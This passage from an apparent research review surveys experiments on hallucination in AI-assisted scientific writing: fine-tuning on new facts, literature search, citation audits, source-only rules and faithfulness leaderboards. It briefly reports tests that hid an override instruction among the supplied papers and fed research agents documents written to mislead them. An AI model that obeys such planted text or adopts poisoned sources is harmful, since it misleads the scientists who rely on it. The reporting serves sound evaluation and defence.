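The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out which questions the model could already answer, they put each one to it many times with different example questions in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

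The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. With early stopping, which means ending training when performance on a separate set of questions peaks, it learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. With longer training, it learned them all and began to get other questions wrong. When half the facts in the training set were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data.

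The damage was much greater when every training fact was unknown to the model. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. Errors also appeared on unrelated subjects. For example, training on unknown facts about locations could cause errors about who founded a company.

Teaching the model to abstain reduced its wrong answers. When the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

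Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had picked up a habit of answering without a basis in what it knew. Later work by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, supports a different explanation. They repeated the experiment on three newer models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. As the models learned 8,000 new facts, their accuracy on facts they already knew fell by about 15 percentage points. Without the new facts, it stayed stable.

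Kaplan and colleagues then varied the names in the new facts. After a model learned that an invented city called "Bergadena" was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, learning their locations caused almost no such errors, even with a million new facts. If the errors came from a general habit of guessing or a shortage of space in the weights, both kinds of name should have caused similar damage. They concluded that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

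The same study found that a method called self-distillation reduced the loss of known facts. The developer saves a copy of the model after a short first round of training, then penalises the model during further training if its probabilities move too far from the copy's. The loss shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

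*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), from Huawei, found that the risk of hallucination depends less on the overall share of new facts than on whether all the facts of one type are new. Adding a small number of known facts back late in training greatly reduced the errors. A careful developer can therefore avoid most of the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found.

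### From published papers to a laboratory's records

These results give a laboratory little reason to expect that training a model on its own files will reduce hallucinations, but the experiments did not test this directly. The scientific models in SciFactCheck had 7 to 70 billion weights, and most are old. SciTulu, for example, descends from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Current commercial models may lose less from fine-tuning, but they may not, since the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe comes from similarity between facts, not from a lack of capacity.

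Scientific models are also trained on different text from a laboratory's notebooks. Their developers use published papers, textbooks and questions about them, which cover many subjects and often repeat the same facts. The notebooks are smaller and narrower, and most of their content is not in any public text. Nearly all the readings in them would be new to the model, which is risky according to the Huawei study. Sample codes resemble the random names that were harmless in Kaplan's experiment, but notes about a familiar enzyme could interfere with what the model learned about it from the literature.

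Developers also fine-tune models in different ways. S1-Base's developers continued its training on 170 million scientific documents, while SciTulu's used about 70,000 instructions for working with scientific papers, mixed with general instructions. Training like SciTulu's is meant to help a model work with a paper it has been given, but Abu Ahmad and colleagues gave the models no papers, so their results may understate the benefits of such training. They note that they cannot separate the effects of the text, the method and the mixture of data.

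A laboratory would probably also need to turn its files into questions and answers. *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature* (2026) describes one way to do this, using documents about 32 programs for calculating genetic risk scores. The researchers used Google's Gemini to write most of the training material, which came to more than 28,000 question-and-answer pairs. This saves a lot of work, but if Gemini makes a mistake about a document, the new model learns it as fact.

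Even successful training gives imperfect recall. In Kaplan's experiment, one model correctly answered 94.6% of the questions about new facts on which it had trained, using ordinary fine-tuning. If a laboratory's model did equally well on 1,000 readings, it would get 54 wrong. A researcher who needs the reading for 37 °C can put the table of readings in the prompt instead.

A direct test would compare a current model with a copy fine-tuned on one laboratory's records. Both would draft the same passages, with and without the relevant records in the prompt. Every prompt would give the same instruction about leaving gaps, because a difference in permission to leave them could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of training. The experimenters would also test a copy fine-tuned on a different laboratory's records, to see whether any improvement came from the facts or only from practice with the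 format.

Some requests should be for measurements the laboratory never made, such as the enzyme's activity at 50 °C. Reviewers who did not know which model had written each draft would count invented results, fabricated references and unsupported claims separately. The experimenters would also need to ask the model the same general scientific questions before and after training, to see what it had lost. For most laboratories, the decisive comparison would be between the two versions of the model with the records in both prompts, since a laboratory that can train a model on its files can also put them in the prompt.

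## Experiments on letting a model search the literature

A model that can search can copy a paper's title from an index instead of recalling it from its weights. Search can prevent almost all fabricated references if software controls which works the model may cite. It is less effective at preventing errors in a reference's details, and least effective at preventing unsupported claims, because the model still has to interpret what it finds.

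### From a question to a cited sentence

Suppose that the enzyme in the storage table is a lipase, a type of enzyme that breaks down fats. It lost 60% of its activity in a week at 37 °C, and the laboratory asks a search-based system why. In this invented example, three papers bear on the question. Paper A shows that this lipase unfolds at 60 °C, and paper B shows that a different lipase unfolds at 37 °C. Paper C has the right answer, which is that traces of another enzyme slowly digest the lipase at 37 °C, but it is behind a paywall. A typical system works in six steps:

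1. Software prepares an index in advance. It splits every paper it can obtain into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Paper C is missing because the software could not get past the paywall.
2. The software or the model turns the question into a query. "Lipase unfolding at 37 °C" would be a poor query, because it assumes an explanation and steers the search away from digestion.
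3. The software ranks the passages by how well they match the query. Papers A and B both rank highly, since both are about lipases and heat.
4. The model reads the top few passages. The one from paper A reports unfolding but not the temperature, which the paper gives a page earlier.
5. The model writes "This lipase unfolds at 37 °C", combining the enzyme in paper A with the temperature in paper B.
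6. The model or the software attaches references to both papers.

Both references are real, and their details may all be correct, but neither paper supports the sentence. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether a reference exists, whether its details are right and whether it supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds a fourth criterion, whether the source is good enough for the reader's purpose.

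Simple systems run these steps once. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of retrieval systems, that the model then cannot pause to request missing information and may invent it. A research agent repeats the steps, and the model decides what to search for next and when to stop. ChatGPT and Gemini offer such agents under the name "deep research".

An agent can recover from a poor first query, but it also has more opportunities to make mistakes. Some agents divide the work between several copies of a model. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines a design in which the copy that writes the report can draw on a plan and on one-page notes by other copies. If a note misrepresents a paper, the report may repeat the mistake.

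### OpenScholar

The research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington built OpenScholar, an openly available system that answers questions about scientific literature. Asai, He and colleagues described it in the preprint *OpenScholar* (2024), and Ai2 announced in *Now in Nature* (2026) that *Nature* had accepted the work.

Its index covers 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of 250 words, each with its paper's title attached. For each question, the software finds the 100 passages closest in meaning and adds results from a keyword search and a web search. A small second model then reads the question together with each passage and ranks them again. This is slower than comparing lists of numbers that represent the texts, but it judges relevance better. For questions that need several papers, the top ten passages go to the model that writes the answer.

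After a first draft, the writing model generates up to three comments on what to improve, searches again if a comment points to missing content, and revises the draft for each comment in turn. Finally, it adds citations to claims that need them but have none. Because the model is looking for a paper to fit a sentence it has already written, it may cite one that is related to the claim but doesn't support it.

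The preprint compares how often the systems cited papers that do not exist:

| System | Nonexistent papers, computer science | Nonexistent papers, biomedicine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no search | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o, no search | 78.7% | 94.8% |

GPT-4o did much worse here than in Topaz's test, where it fabricated 35.9% of references, so the task clearly has a large effect on the rate. OpenScholar's rate of zero is due more to its design than to its model, because the model cites each passage by number and each number belongs to a real paper in the index. When Abu Ahmad's group asked OpenScholar-8B for references from memory, only about 31% seem to have been valid.

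To measure support, Asai and colleagues used a citation score from 0 to 100. It combines the share of claims that have a supporting citation with the share of citations that support their claim. A separate score rates the answer's correctness, mainly against lists of key points drawn up by experts. On 100 computer science questions, GPT-4o scored as follows:

| GPT-4o with | Correctness | Citation score |
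|---|---|---|
| No search | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| Search and a single draft | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| The full OpenScholar procedure | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| The full procedure without the second ranking | 52.4 | 22.9 |
| The full procedure without self-criticism | 55.1 | 31.0 |

Search made the largest difference, and self-criticism did not make up for badly chosen passages. Removing self-criticism from the smaller OpenScholar-8B raised its citation score from 47.9 to 50.2, possibly because a weak model cannot spot its own mistakes.

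The scoring can count a sentence as unsupported when its citation is in an adjacent sentence, and a true claim can have the wrong citation. A citation score of 39.5 therefore does not mean that 60% of the claims were false. Asai and colleagues describe OpenScholar's citation accuracy as on par with that of human experts. Still, although OpenScholar never cited a nonexistent paper, it often failed to match its claims with its sources.

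### What the experts preferred

Asai's group also asked 16 scientists to compare the systems' answers to 108 questions with answers that other experts had written. The experts had spent almost an hour on each answer. The scientists preferred the system's answer to the expert's 70% of the time for OpenScholar with GPT-4o, 51% for OpenScholar-8B, and 32% for GPT-4o without search.

The main reason was coverage. OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which might have swayed the judges. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o shorten 50 of them to about the length of the human answers. The judges still rated the shortened answers equal to or better than the human ones 75% of the time.

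This result is better evidence about usefulness than about hallucination. Judges spent about five minutes on each comparison and scored organisation, coverage and relevance. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may not have checked facts and citations carefully. In a sample of 59 explanations, only 9% gave citations as a reason for the preference. A judge who liked an answer's breadth could easily miss the lipase error in five minutes.

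### Correct papers with incorrect details

*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (April 2026) tested whether models with web search describe real papers correctly. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 papers and asked for the full entry in BibTeX, a standard format for storing a reference's details. The models did not have to choose the papers, so the test isolates errors in describing them.

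The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every detail. Results depended strongly on how well known the paper was:

| Papers | Details correct | Entries fully correct, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Published in 2025 or 2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

Most errors were omissions, with about 10% of all details missing and under 2% invented, which makes these entries much safer than references a model writes from memory. But the scoring checked only the first author's surname. When the researchers required every author's surname to match, the share of correct author lists fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. Part of that drop comes from shortened lists and differences in how names are written.

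The models searched for 97.4% of the papers, so failure to search explains little of the error. The researchers believe that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory instead of copying them. That would explain why the models did best on famous papers, but the companies' software does not show where a model got each detail. Recent papers may also be harder to find, or have incomplete records.

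As a remedy, the researchers used clibib, a program that takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the stored record through Zotero, a widely used reference manager. They first let GPT-5 and Claude call the program while searching. This raised the share of correct details from 80.9% to 85.3%, but made 4.8% of the previously correct details wrong.

A two-stage procedure worked better. The model wrote its entry as before, and the software then fetched the record. The model revised the entry against that record without searching further. Across all three models, 91.5% of details and 78.3% of entries were correct after revision, and only 0.8% of the details that had already been correct got worse.

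The researchers credit this improvement to separating search from revision. Another likely cause is that the software in the two-stage version took the paper's web address or DOI from the test's own data, while in the other version the model had to find an identifier itself. Scientists can expect something like the two-stage result if they already have a DOI, but not if they have only a vague description of the paper.

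References may be more accurate still when software, rather than the model, copies the publication details. The same study describes an experiment by Szeider (2026) on 104 computing papers. When software exported the record straight from a database, 82.7% of references were perfect, compared with 28.2% when the model relied on web search. Software like this could have supplied the retracted *PNAS* commentary with correct references for its PubMed numbers.

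### Working links and unsupported sentences

SourceCheckup automatically tests whether the sources a model cites support its medical answers. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page, and the model under test answers it and lists sources. GPT-4 then splits the answer into statements and compares each one with every source. A statement passes if any source supports it, even one that the model did not attach to it. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 statement-source pairs, which was higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another.

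*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. Even with GPT-4o using web search, about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

The earlier version shows that a cited source can exist without fully supporting the answer. Models without search gave working web addresses only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with search did not have this problem, but nearly half its answers still lacked full support.

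The broadest recent audit is by Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. They ran 14 models as research agents and checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged topic and support, and people reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts on support to calibrate it. These are the results for five of the models:

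| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |

A reader who clicks on a citation will almost always find a working page on the right subject, so it is easy to overlook when the page does not support the claim. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5.

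The support figures may be too low. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the preceding sentences without citations, including any it was not meant to support. The software also scored a fact as unsupported if the judge was uncertain. Each model also seems to have answered only 30 questions. The researchers mention 130, but every published success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth.

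Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their tools. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of citations with working links and relevant sources both stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. Alternatively, longer searches may lead to more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Either way, telling an agent to search more is a poor way to make its citations more accurate.

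In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research products whose makers had promoted them as avoiding hallucination. The products, now two years old, hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so the figures cover more than invented cases.

### How a search leads to a wrong answer

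Sometimes the search finds nothing relevant, often because the best paper is not freely available. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists assessed an AI-written review of cross-education, in which training one limb strengthens the other. Of the review's 62 citations, 52 led to open-access copies. Two led only to web pages listing articles on a topic, so the specialists could not tell which article the model was citing. The model also cited copies of the same work on different websites as if they were separate studies. OpenScholar also has limited access to the literature because it does not use papers that require a subscription.

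If a search finds no suitable paper, a model may rely on what it learned in training or cite a related paper that doesn't support the claim. Onweller's audit found a gap between relevance and support, 46 percentage points for GPT-5.4, which is consistent with models often citing such papers. The experiment on the 8-billion-weight Llama model described earlier is also consistent with this, because shared names strongly influenced whether the model added a citation.

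Sources may also conflict. If the system in the lipase example could read paper C, it would find one paper that suggests unfolding and another that shows digestion. A fluent answer might mention only one, or claim that both processes cause the loss when no paper tested them together. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each important claim to specific evidence and display contradictions. A scientist could then see that the explanation is in dispute.

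A retrieved document that is itself wrong is a more difficult case. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents that argued for false conclusions, varied their style and apparent authority, and gave them to research agents, including Gemini Deep Research. Models consistently recognised the documents as misleading when asked to assess them directly, but agents could still adopt the false conclusions during a long investigation. Checks before and after the research reduced this but did not stop it, and the researchers recommend checking evidence throughout. An answer based on such a document might pass SourceCheckup, because the source does support it.

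Preprints create a milder version of the problem. Two preprints cited in the review of cross-education differed meaningfully from the published articles. A model may also copy a fabricated reference from a paper it reads without looking for the study itself. Software that requires every cited work to have its own entry in a reliable index would catch most of these fabricated references.

### What better search and abstention have improved

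Search can greatly improve a model's accuracy when other conditions stay nearly the same. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, GPT-4o answered 130 neurology questions four times each. Alone, it was correct 60% of the time and plainly wrong 12% of the time. When it could retrieve passages from documents, it was correct 87% of the time and plainly wrong 4% of the time. Online search was tested with a different model, which was correct 67% of the time, so the result does not show that online search is worse than a document collection.

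Invented web addresses are now largely preventable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that 10.7% of the addresses from two research agents had probably never existed, compared with 4.8% from eight models with ordinary search. The difference came from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight models with ordinary search. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's agent could cite only pages it had visited, though they could not inspect its software.

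The same researchers gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works and whether the Internet Archive has ever stored a copy, and let them replace any address that failed. The share of broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors, but nearly nine in ten of those sampled were live or accessible. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its addresses remained broken.

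The best current figure for support in Onweller's audit is 76.8%, for Claude Opus 4.5. It is not comparable with the roughly 70% for GPT-4o in SourceCheckup, because SourceCheckup counted a statement as supported if any source in the answer supported it, while Onweller's group checked the particular page cited. Neither audit covers the models released in the second half of 2026, which may do better.

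Abstention should help most when a search finds nothing. Of the three products tested by do Rosario, Younes and Pires, two usually declined when the documents held no answer, so systems that search can abstain. But a model can abstain only if it detects that evidence is missing, and it may not detect this when its search has returned two papers on lipases and heat, neither of which answers the question.

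## Experiments that confine a model to supplied papers and data

When a laboratory gives a model a fixed set of papers and a table of results, the model does not have to search for sources, but it still has to detect what they leave out. In the most direct experiments, researchers therefore ask for information that the supplied material does not contain and record whether the model leaves a gap or fills it.

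### Four papers and six subtopics

Jha and colleagues tested the source-only rule of their *Paper Pilot* on two OpenAI models, the small GPT-4o-mini and the more capable GPT-5.2. Each model received four real arXiv papers and had to write a related-work section of about 600 words on six subtopics. The prompt required at least one citation for each subtopic, but none of the papers supported the last two. A scientist makes the same kind of demand by asking for a paragraph on industrial uses when no paper in the folder mentions any.

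In one condition, the researchers asked the model for polished, well-cited prose and let it draw on any literature from its training. In the other, they gave it the source-only rule, with its "TBD" placeholder for gaps. They used three sets of papers and collected 90 drafts. Software looked up every arXiv identifier in the drafts and compared the cited author and year with arXiv's records, so the scores do not depend on another language model's judgement.

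| Model | Source-only rule | False references | Uncovered subtopics marked as gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0 of 120 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 0 of 108 | 58 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 34 of 135 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 0 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

Of GPT-5.2's 34 false references, 7 had identifiers that do not exist. The other 27 had identifiers belonging to papers with a different author or year. Because the drafts cited papers by surname, year and identifier, without a title, some of the 27 may be real papers cited with the wrong identifier rather than fabricated references.

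Another 41 of the 135 references were to real papers outside the supplied set. The remaining 60 were to the four supplied papers, all of which GPT-5.2 cited in each of the 15 drafts. It also cited all four in every draft written under the rule, so the rule's only effect on its references was to remove the 75 that came from elsewhere. Of those, 45% were false, and the other 41 were real references, some of which a scientist might have wanted. In Topaz's test, the same model fabricated 36.4% of references from memory. The two studies define a false reference differently, but having four good papers in the prompt does not seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more reliable when it cited anything else.

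GPT-4o-mini gave no false references even without the rule, but it wrote confidently about all 60 unsupported subtopics without citing anything. Such uncited text may be harder to catch than a false reference, because readers have no citation to look up.

The software checked only whether each cited paper belonged to the set, so a model could pass by citing one of the four papers for a claim that paper never makes. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence about false references and marked gaps, but little about whether the rule reduces unsupported claims on the subtopics the papers cover.

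### Forbidding other sources and permitting a gap

Both conditions supplied the same four papers, so the improvement came from the instructions, which differed in several ways. The source-only version forbade other literature and invention, and allowed the model to leave gaps. The comparison version invited the model to use outside literature and, because every subtopic needed a citation, gave it no acceptable way to report that a source was missing. A scientist who pastes in four papers without inviting other sources might therefore see fewer false references than GPT-5.2 produced under the comparison instructions.

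Jha and colleagues did not test two conditions that would help separate the causes. In the first, the model could cite outside literature or leave a placeholder. If false references largely disappeared, the option to leave a placeholder would account for most of the benefit, and a laboratory could keep many of the real outside references. In the second, the model could cite only the four papers and could not leave a placeholder. It might then cite one of them for a subtopic that the paper does not discuss, which would replace a false reference with an unsupported claim.

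A rule that works in one task may fail in another. In the test by do Rosario, Younes and Pires, Google's product had a similar instruction but almost never declined to answer, perhaps because it could often answer from its training. The *Paper Pilot* rule was also unusually explicit. It prohibited citing any other work "even if you are certain it exists", and specified that a draft with an outside citation fails while placeholders are acceptable.

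### Quantities missing from a results table

In a second benchmark, the same researchers supplied a table of results and asked for a Results section reporting five findings. The table lacked the quantity needed for two of them, such as a p-value (a measure of statistical significance), a 95% confidence interval or the computing time. The enzyme table has a similar gap. It gives only one activity value for each temperature and day, but testing whether the difference between 25 °C and 37 °C is statistically significant would require the readings from individual samples.

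| Model | Missing quantities given an invented number, no rule | With the rule | Marked as gaps with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 of 60 | 16 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Without the rule, the models invented p-values below 0.001, processing times in milliseconds and hours of computing. These are serious errors in a paper. Readers would take such a p-value, for example, as evidence that chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. Both conditions again supplied the same data, and without the rule both models added numbers even though the correct table was in the prompt.

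The software also checked every number in the drafts against the table and simple calculations from it. With the rule, the share of numbers that matched neither fell from 21% to 5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13% to 4% for GPT-5.2. Some of the remaining mismatches may be harmless, since a Results section can round or restate data in ways the software does not recognise.

Checking whether a draft's numbers appear in the supplied data can miss invented results. In GPT-4o-mini's drafts with the rule, the software found only 9 unmatched numbers but counted 16 cases in which the model invented a number for a missing quantity. Some of those numbers were probably in the table but referred to something else. For example, a draft that reported 20 units per mg at 50 °C would pass the check because the enzyme table lists 20 for 37 °C. Whoever checks a draft has to confirm what each number refers to as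 well as whether it appears in the data.

### Limits of the two benchmarks

The researchers built the system they were testing, and both models come from one company. The tables in the second benchmark are synthetic, and the researchers describe that part as preliminary. They also used short drafts and a condensed version of their rules, so the results do not show how well a model follows the full rules over a whole manuscript. The rule worked less well when the models polished finished paragraphs.

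The 90 gaps in the first benchmark are repeated attempts at only six unsupported subtopics, two in each of three sets of papers. The published confidence intervals treat every attempt as independent, so the counts look more precise than they are. GPT-5.2's perfect score shows that it followed the rule consistently on these six subtopics, but other subjects might be harder.

When told in a follow-up message that the editor would not accept placeholders, GPT-4o-mini gave false references or references from outside the supplied papers for 72% of the subtopics those papers did not cover, and GPT-5.2 did so for 8%. Hiding an instruction among the supplied papers that the restriction no longer applied had no effect on either model.

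### NotebookLM and general chatbots on the same documents

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) independently compared NotebookLM, which is designed for closed collections, with two general chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT. The researchers collected 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers on the legal dispute over banning TikTok in the United States. In the summer of 2025, they asked each tool five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, using sets of 10, 100 and all 300 documents. ChatGPT could not take the largest set.

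One researcher read the 40 responses sentence by sentence. Two of NotebookLM's 15 responses (13%) contained at least one hallucination, compared with 40% of ChatGPT's and 40% of Gemini's. The paper is inconsistent about which of those two had the smaller sample of ten responses, but this doesn't change either rate.

The difference is suggestive but not conclusive. If all three tools were equally prone to error, NotebookLM would still produce two or fewer of the 12 faulty responses about 7% of the time by chance. The tools also differ in more than one way. NotebookLM and ChatGPT retrieved passages from the documents, while Gemini had the whole collection, about 923,000 tokens, in its prompt. ChatGPT still had a 40% error rate, so retrieval alone does not explain NotebookLM's result. Hagar and colleagues attribute the result to NotebookLM's requirement to cite a source for what it writes, but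 acknowledge that they could not isolate the cause.

None of the five questions included an instruction to use only the documents or to report what was missing. The comparison therefore shows how the products behaved by default, and a source-only instruction might have improved the two general chatbots' answers.

Typically, a tool added an unsupported description of a document, such as its intended audience, or stated someone's opinion as fact. A few responses contained made-up quotations, but most of the errors were not invented names or figures. In a scientific paper, an opinion such as "Okafor suggests that unfolding causes the loss" might become "Unfolding causes the loss". Confining a model to the right documents does not prevent this, because the sentence comes from one of them. A scientist who checks only names and numbers would miss the change.

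### Tests with clinical guidelines and medical manuscripts

Giving models the relevant medical guidelines has produced mixed results. In the neurology test described earlier, GPT-4o gave far more correct answers when it could retrieve passages from documents. That test, reported in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, used questions that neurologists had written from 13 recent guidelines, and two doctors rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Because the guidelines contained the information the models needed, the test shows the benefit of supplying good material but not what a model does when the material lacks the answer.

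Supplying clinical guidelines did not improve leaflets on early diabetic kidney disease in *Comparison of artificial intelligence-generated and physician-generated patient education materials*. Experts rated leaflets that three models had written with and without the guidelines. ERNIE Bot 4.0 did equally well either way. GPT-4o's leaflets were less complete with the guidelines, and ChatGLM4's were less complete and less safe. The researchers suggest that ChatGLM4 may have had trouble processing long texts. The differences are small and spread over several measures, so some may be due to chance.

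The two tests may have had different results because they covered different kinds of fact. Basic advice on a common disease appears many times in a model's training text, so supplying a guideline adds little. A specific recommendation from a recent neurology guideline appears much less often. A laboratory's unpublished readings are even less likely to appear, and a model cannot report them correctly unless someone supplies them.

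A narrower task can suit a confined model well. Many medical journals ask authors to complete a checklist showing where in the manuscript they report their methods. In *CheckSupport*, Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues (2026) describe a program that fills in these checklists with Llama 3.1, a model that runs on an ordinary computer. The program extracts the passages relevant to each part of the checklist. The model then answers one item at a time from those passages, and the prompt encourages it to say when information is missing.

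The developers tested the program on 100 papers about AI in radiology and compared its answers with checklists that experts had completed. It matched the experts on 88% of items. When the developers reviewed the wrong answers, they found no fabricated content. Instead, the model had extracted some information only partly and left some items blank because the paper was incomplete, and some passages were outside the extracted text. The errors were therefore mostly omissions, as one would expect from a strict rule.

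Tripathi and colleagues did not run a version without the safeguards, so their test does not show how much the safeguards helped. The task probably mattered too, because "not reported" is an ordinary answer on a checklist, while a request to report a p-value in a Results section implies that one exists.

### Scoring faithfulness to a supplied text

FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard rank many models by how closely they follow a document in the prompt. Each prompt in Google's FACTS Grounding contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) describes scoring in two stages. Judge models first disqualify answers that do not fulfil the request, so that a model cannot score well by writing almost nothing. They then accept an answer only if the document fully supports it.

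The original version used three judges from different companies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, to limit bias. The final score is an average across these judges and 1,719 examples (Google DeepMind, 2024). One unsupported sentence is enough to fail an answer. If each answer makes 20 independent statements, and each statement has a 98% chance of being supported by the document, about 67% of answers will pass. A model with a score in that range can therefore be right in nearly every sentence and still produce answers that often need correction.

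Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, published results for 15 models on a second version with better judges. They also tested the models on factual questions without any supplied text. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Faithful to the supplied document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
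| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Models that answer more questions from memory are not always more faithful to a supplied document. Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was less faithful, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered far fewer than o3 and was much more faithful. General-knowledge scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a model for a laboratory that supplies its own data. A newer model is not always safer either. GPT-5.1 had a lower combined score than GPT-5, though the score does not show whether GPT-5.1 added more unsupported statements or failed to fulfil more requests.

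The best score has since risen only slightly. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the public ranking with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows such rankings.

### Why the leaderboards disagree

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, gives each model more than 7,700 articles to summarise. The company instructs the model to use only the passage, and not to infer or use its internal knowledge. It also gives the model a sentence to use if it declines. The published rates therefore measure how often models add unsupported content despite being told not to.

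A detection model called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate covers only the articles a model summarised. Because a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, the company also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

In results from late 2025, the small, cheap model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the best models on FACTS Grounding, so the two rankings measure different things. A model that copies sentences from an article will rarely add anything unsupported, as Kalai's theory of copying models would predict. A stronger model may connect statements and draw conclusions, which breaks the rule against inference.

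Scientific papers require some inference. A rule against all inference would exclude even the 96% in the enzyme example, because it is a calculation. A laboratory should permit the model to make calculations from the supplied data and ask it to show them.

The detector's errors also make the percentages less reliable. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), by researchers at the company, reports that specially trained detectors such as HHEM struggle with a difficult set of human-annotated summaries. Their alternative, FaithJudge, shows a judge model several summaries of the same article with hallucinations marked by people, then asks it to assess a new summary. FaithJudge's judgments match people's much more often.

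*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested popular detectors on answers written from supplied documents, some very long, and found that the detectors had ample room for improvement. Asking a general model to judge the answers worked about as well as more specialised methods. Differences of a few percentage points between models on these leaderboards may therefore be due more to the detector than to the models.

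### Longer documents

Vectara divided its articles into ten groups by length and found that hallucination rates generally rose with length. Rates were also consistently higher for complex texts, such as a technical manual, than for simple ones, such as a news article on panic attacks. Both findings matter to laboratories because scientific papers are long and technical.

The longest texts on either leaderboard have about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words, which is only a few journal articles. The scores may therefore be too optimistic for a folder of 40 articles. But length is not the only cause of error. ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on one of Hagar's questions, about two particular documents, even when the set contained only ten documents.

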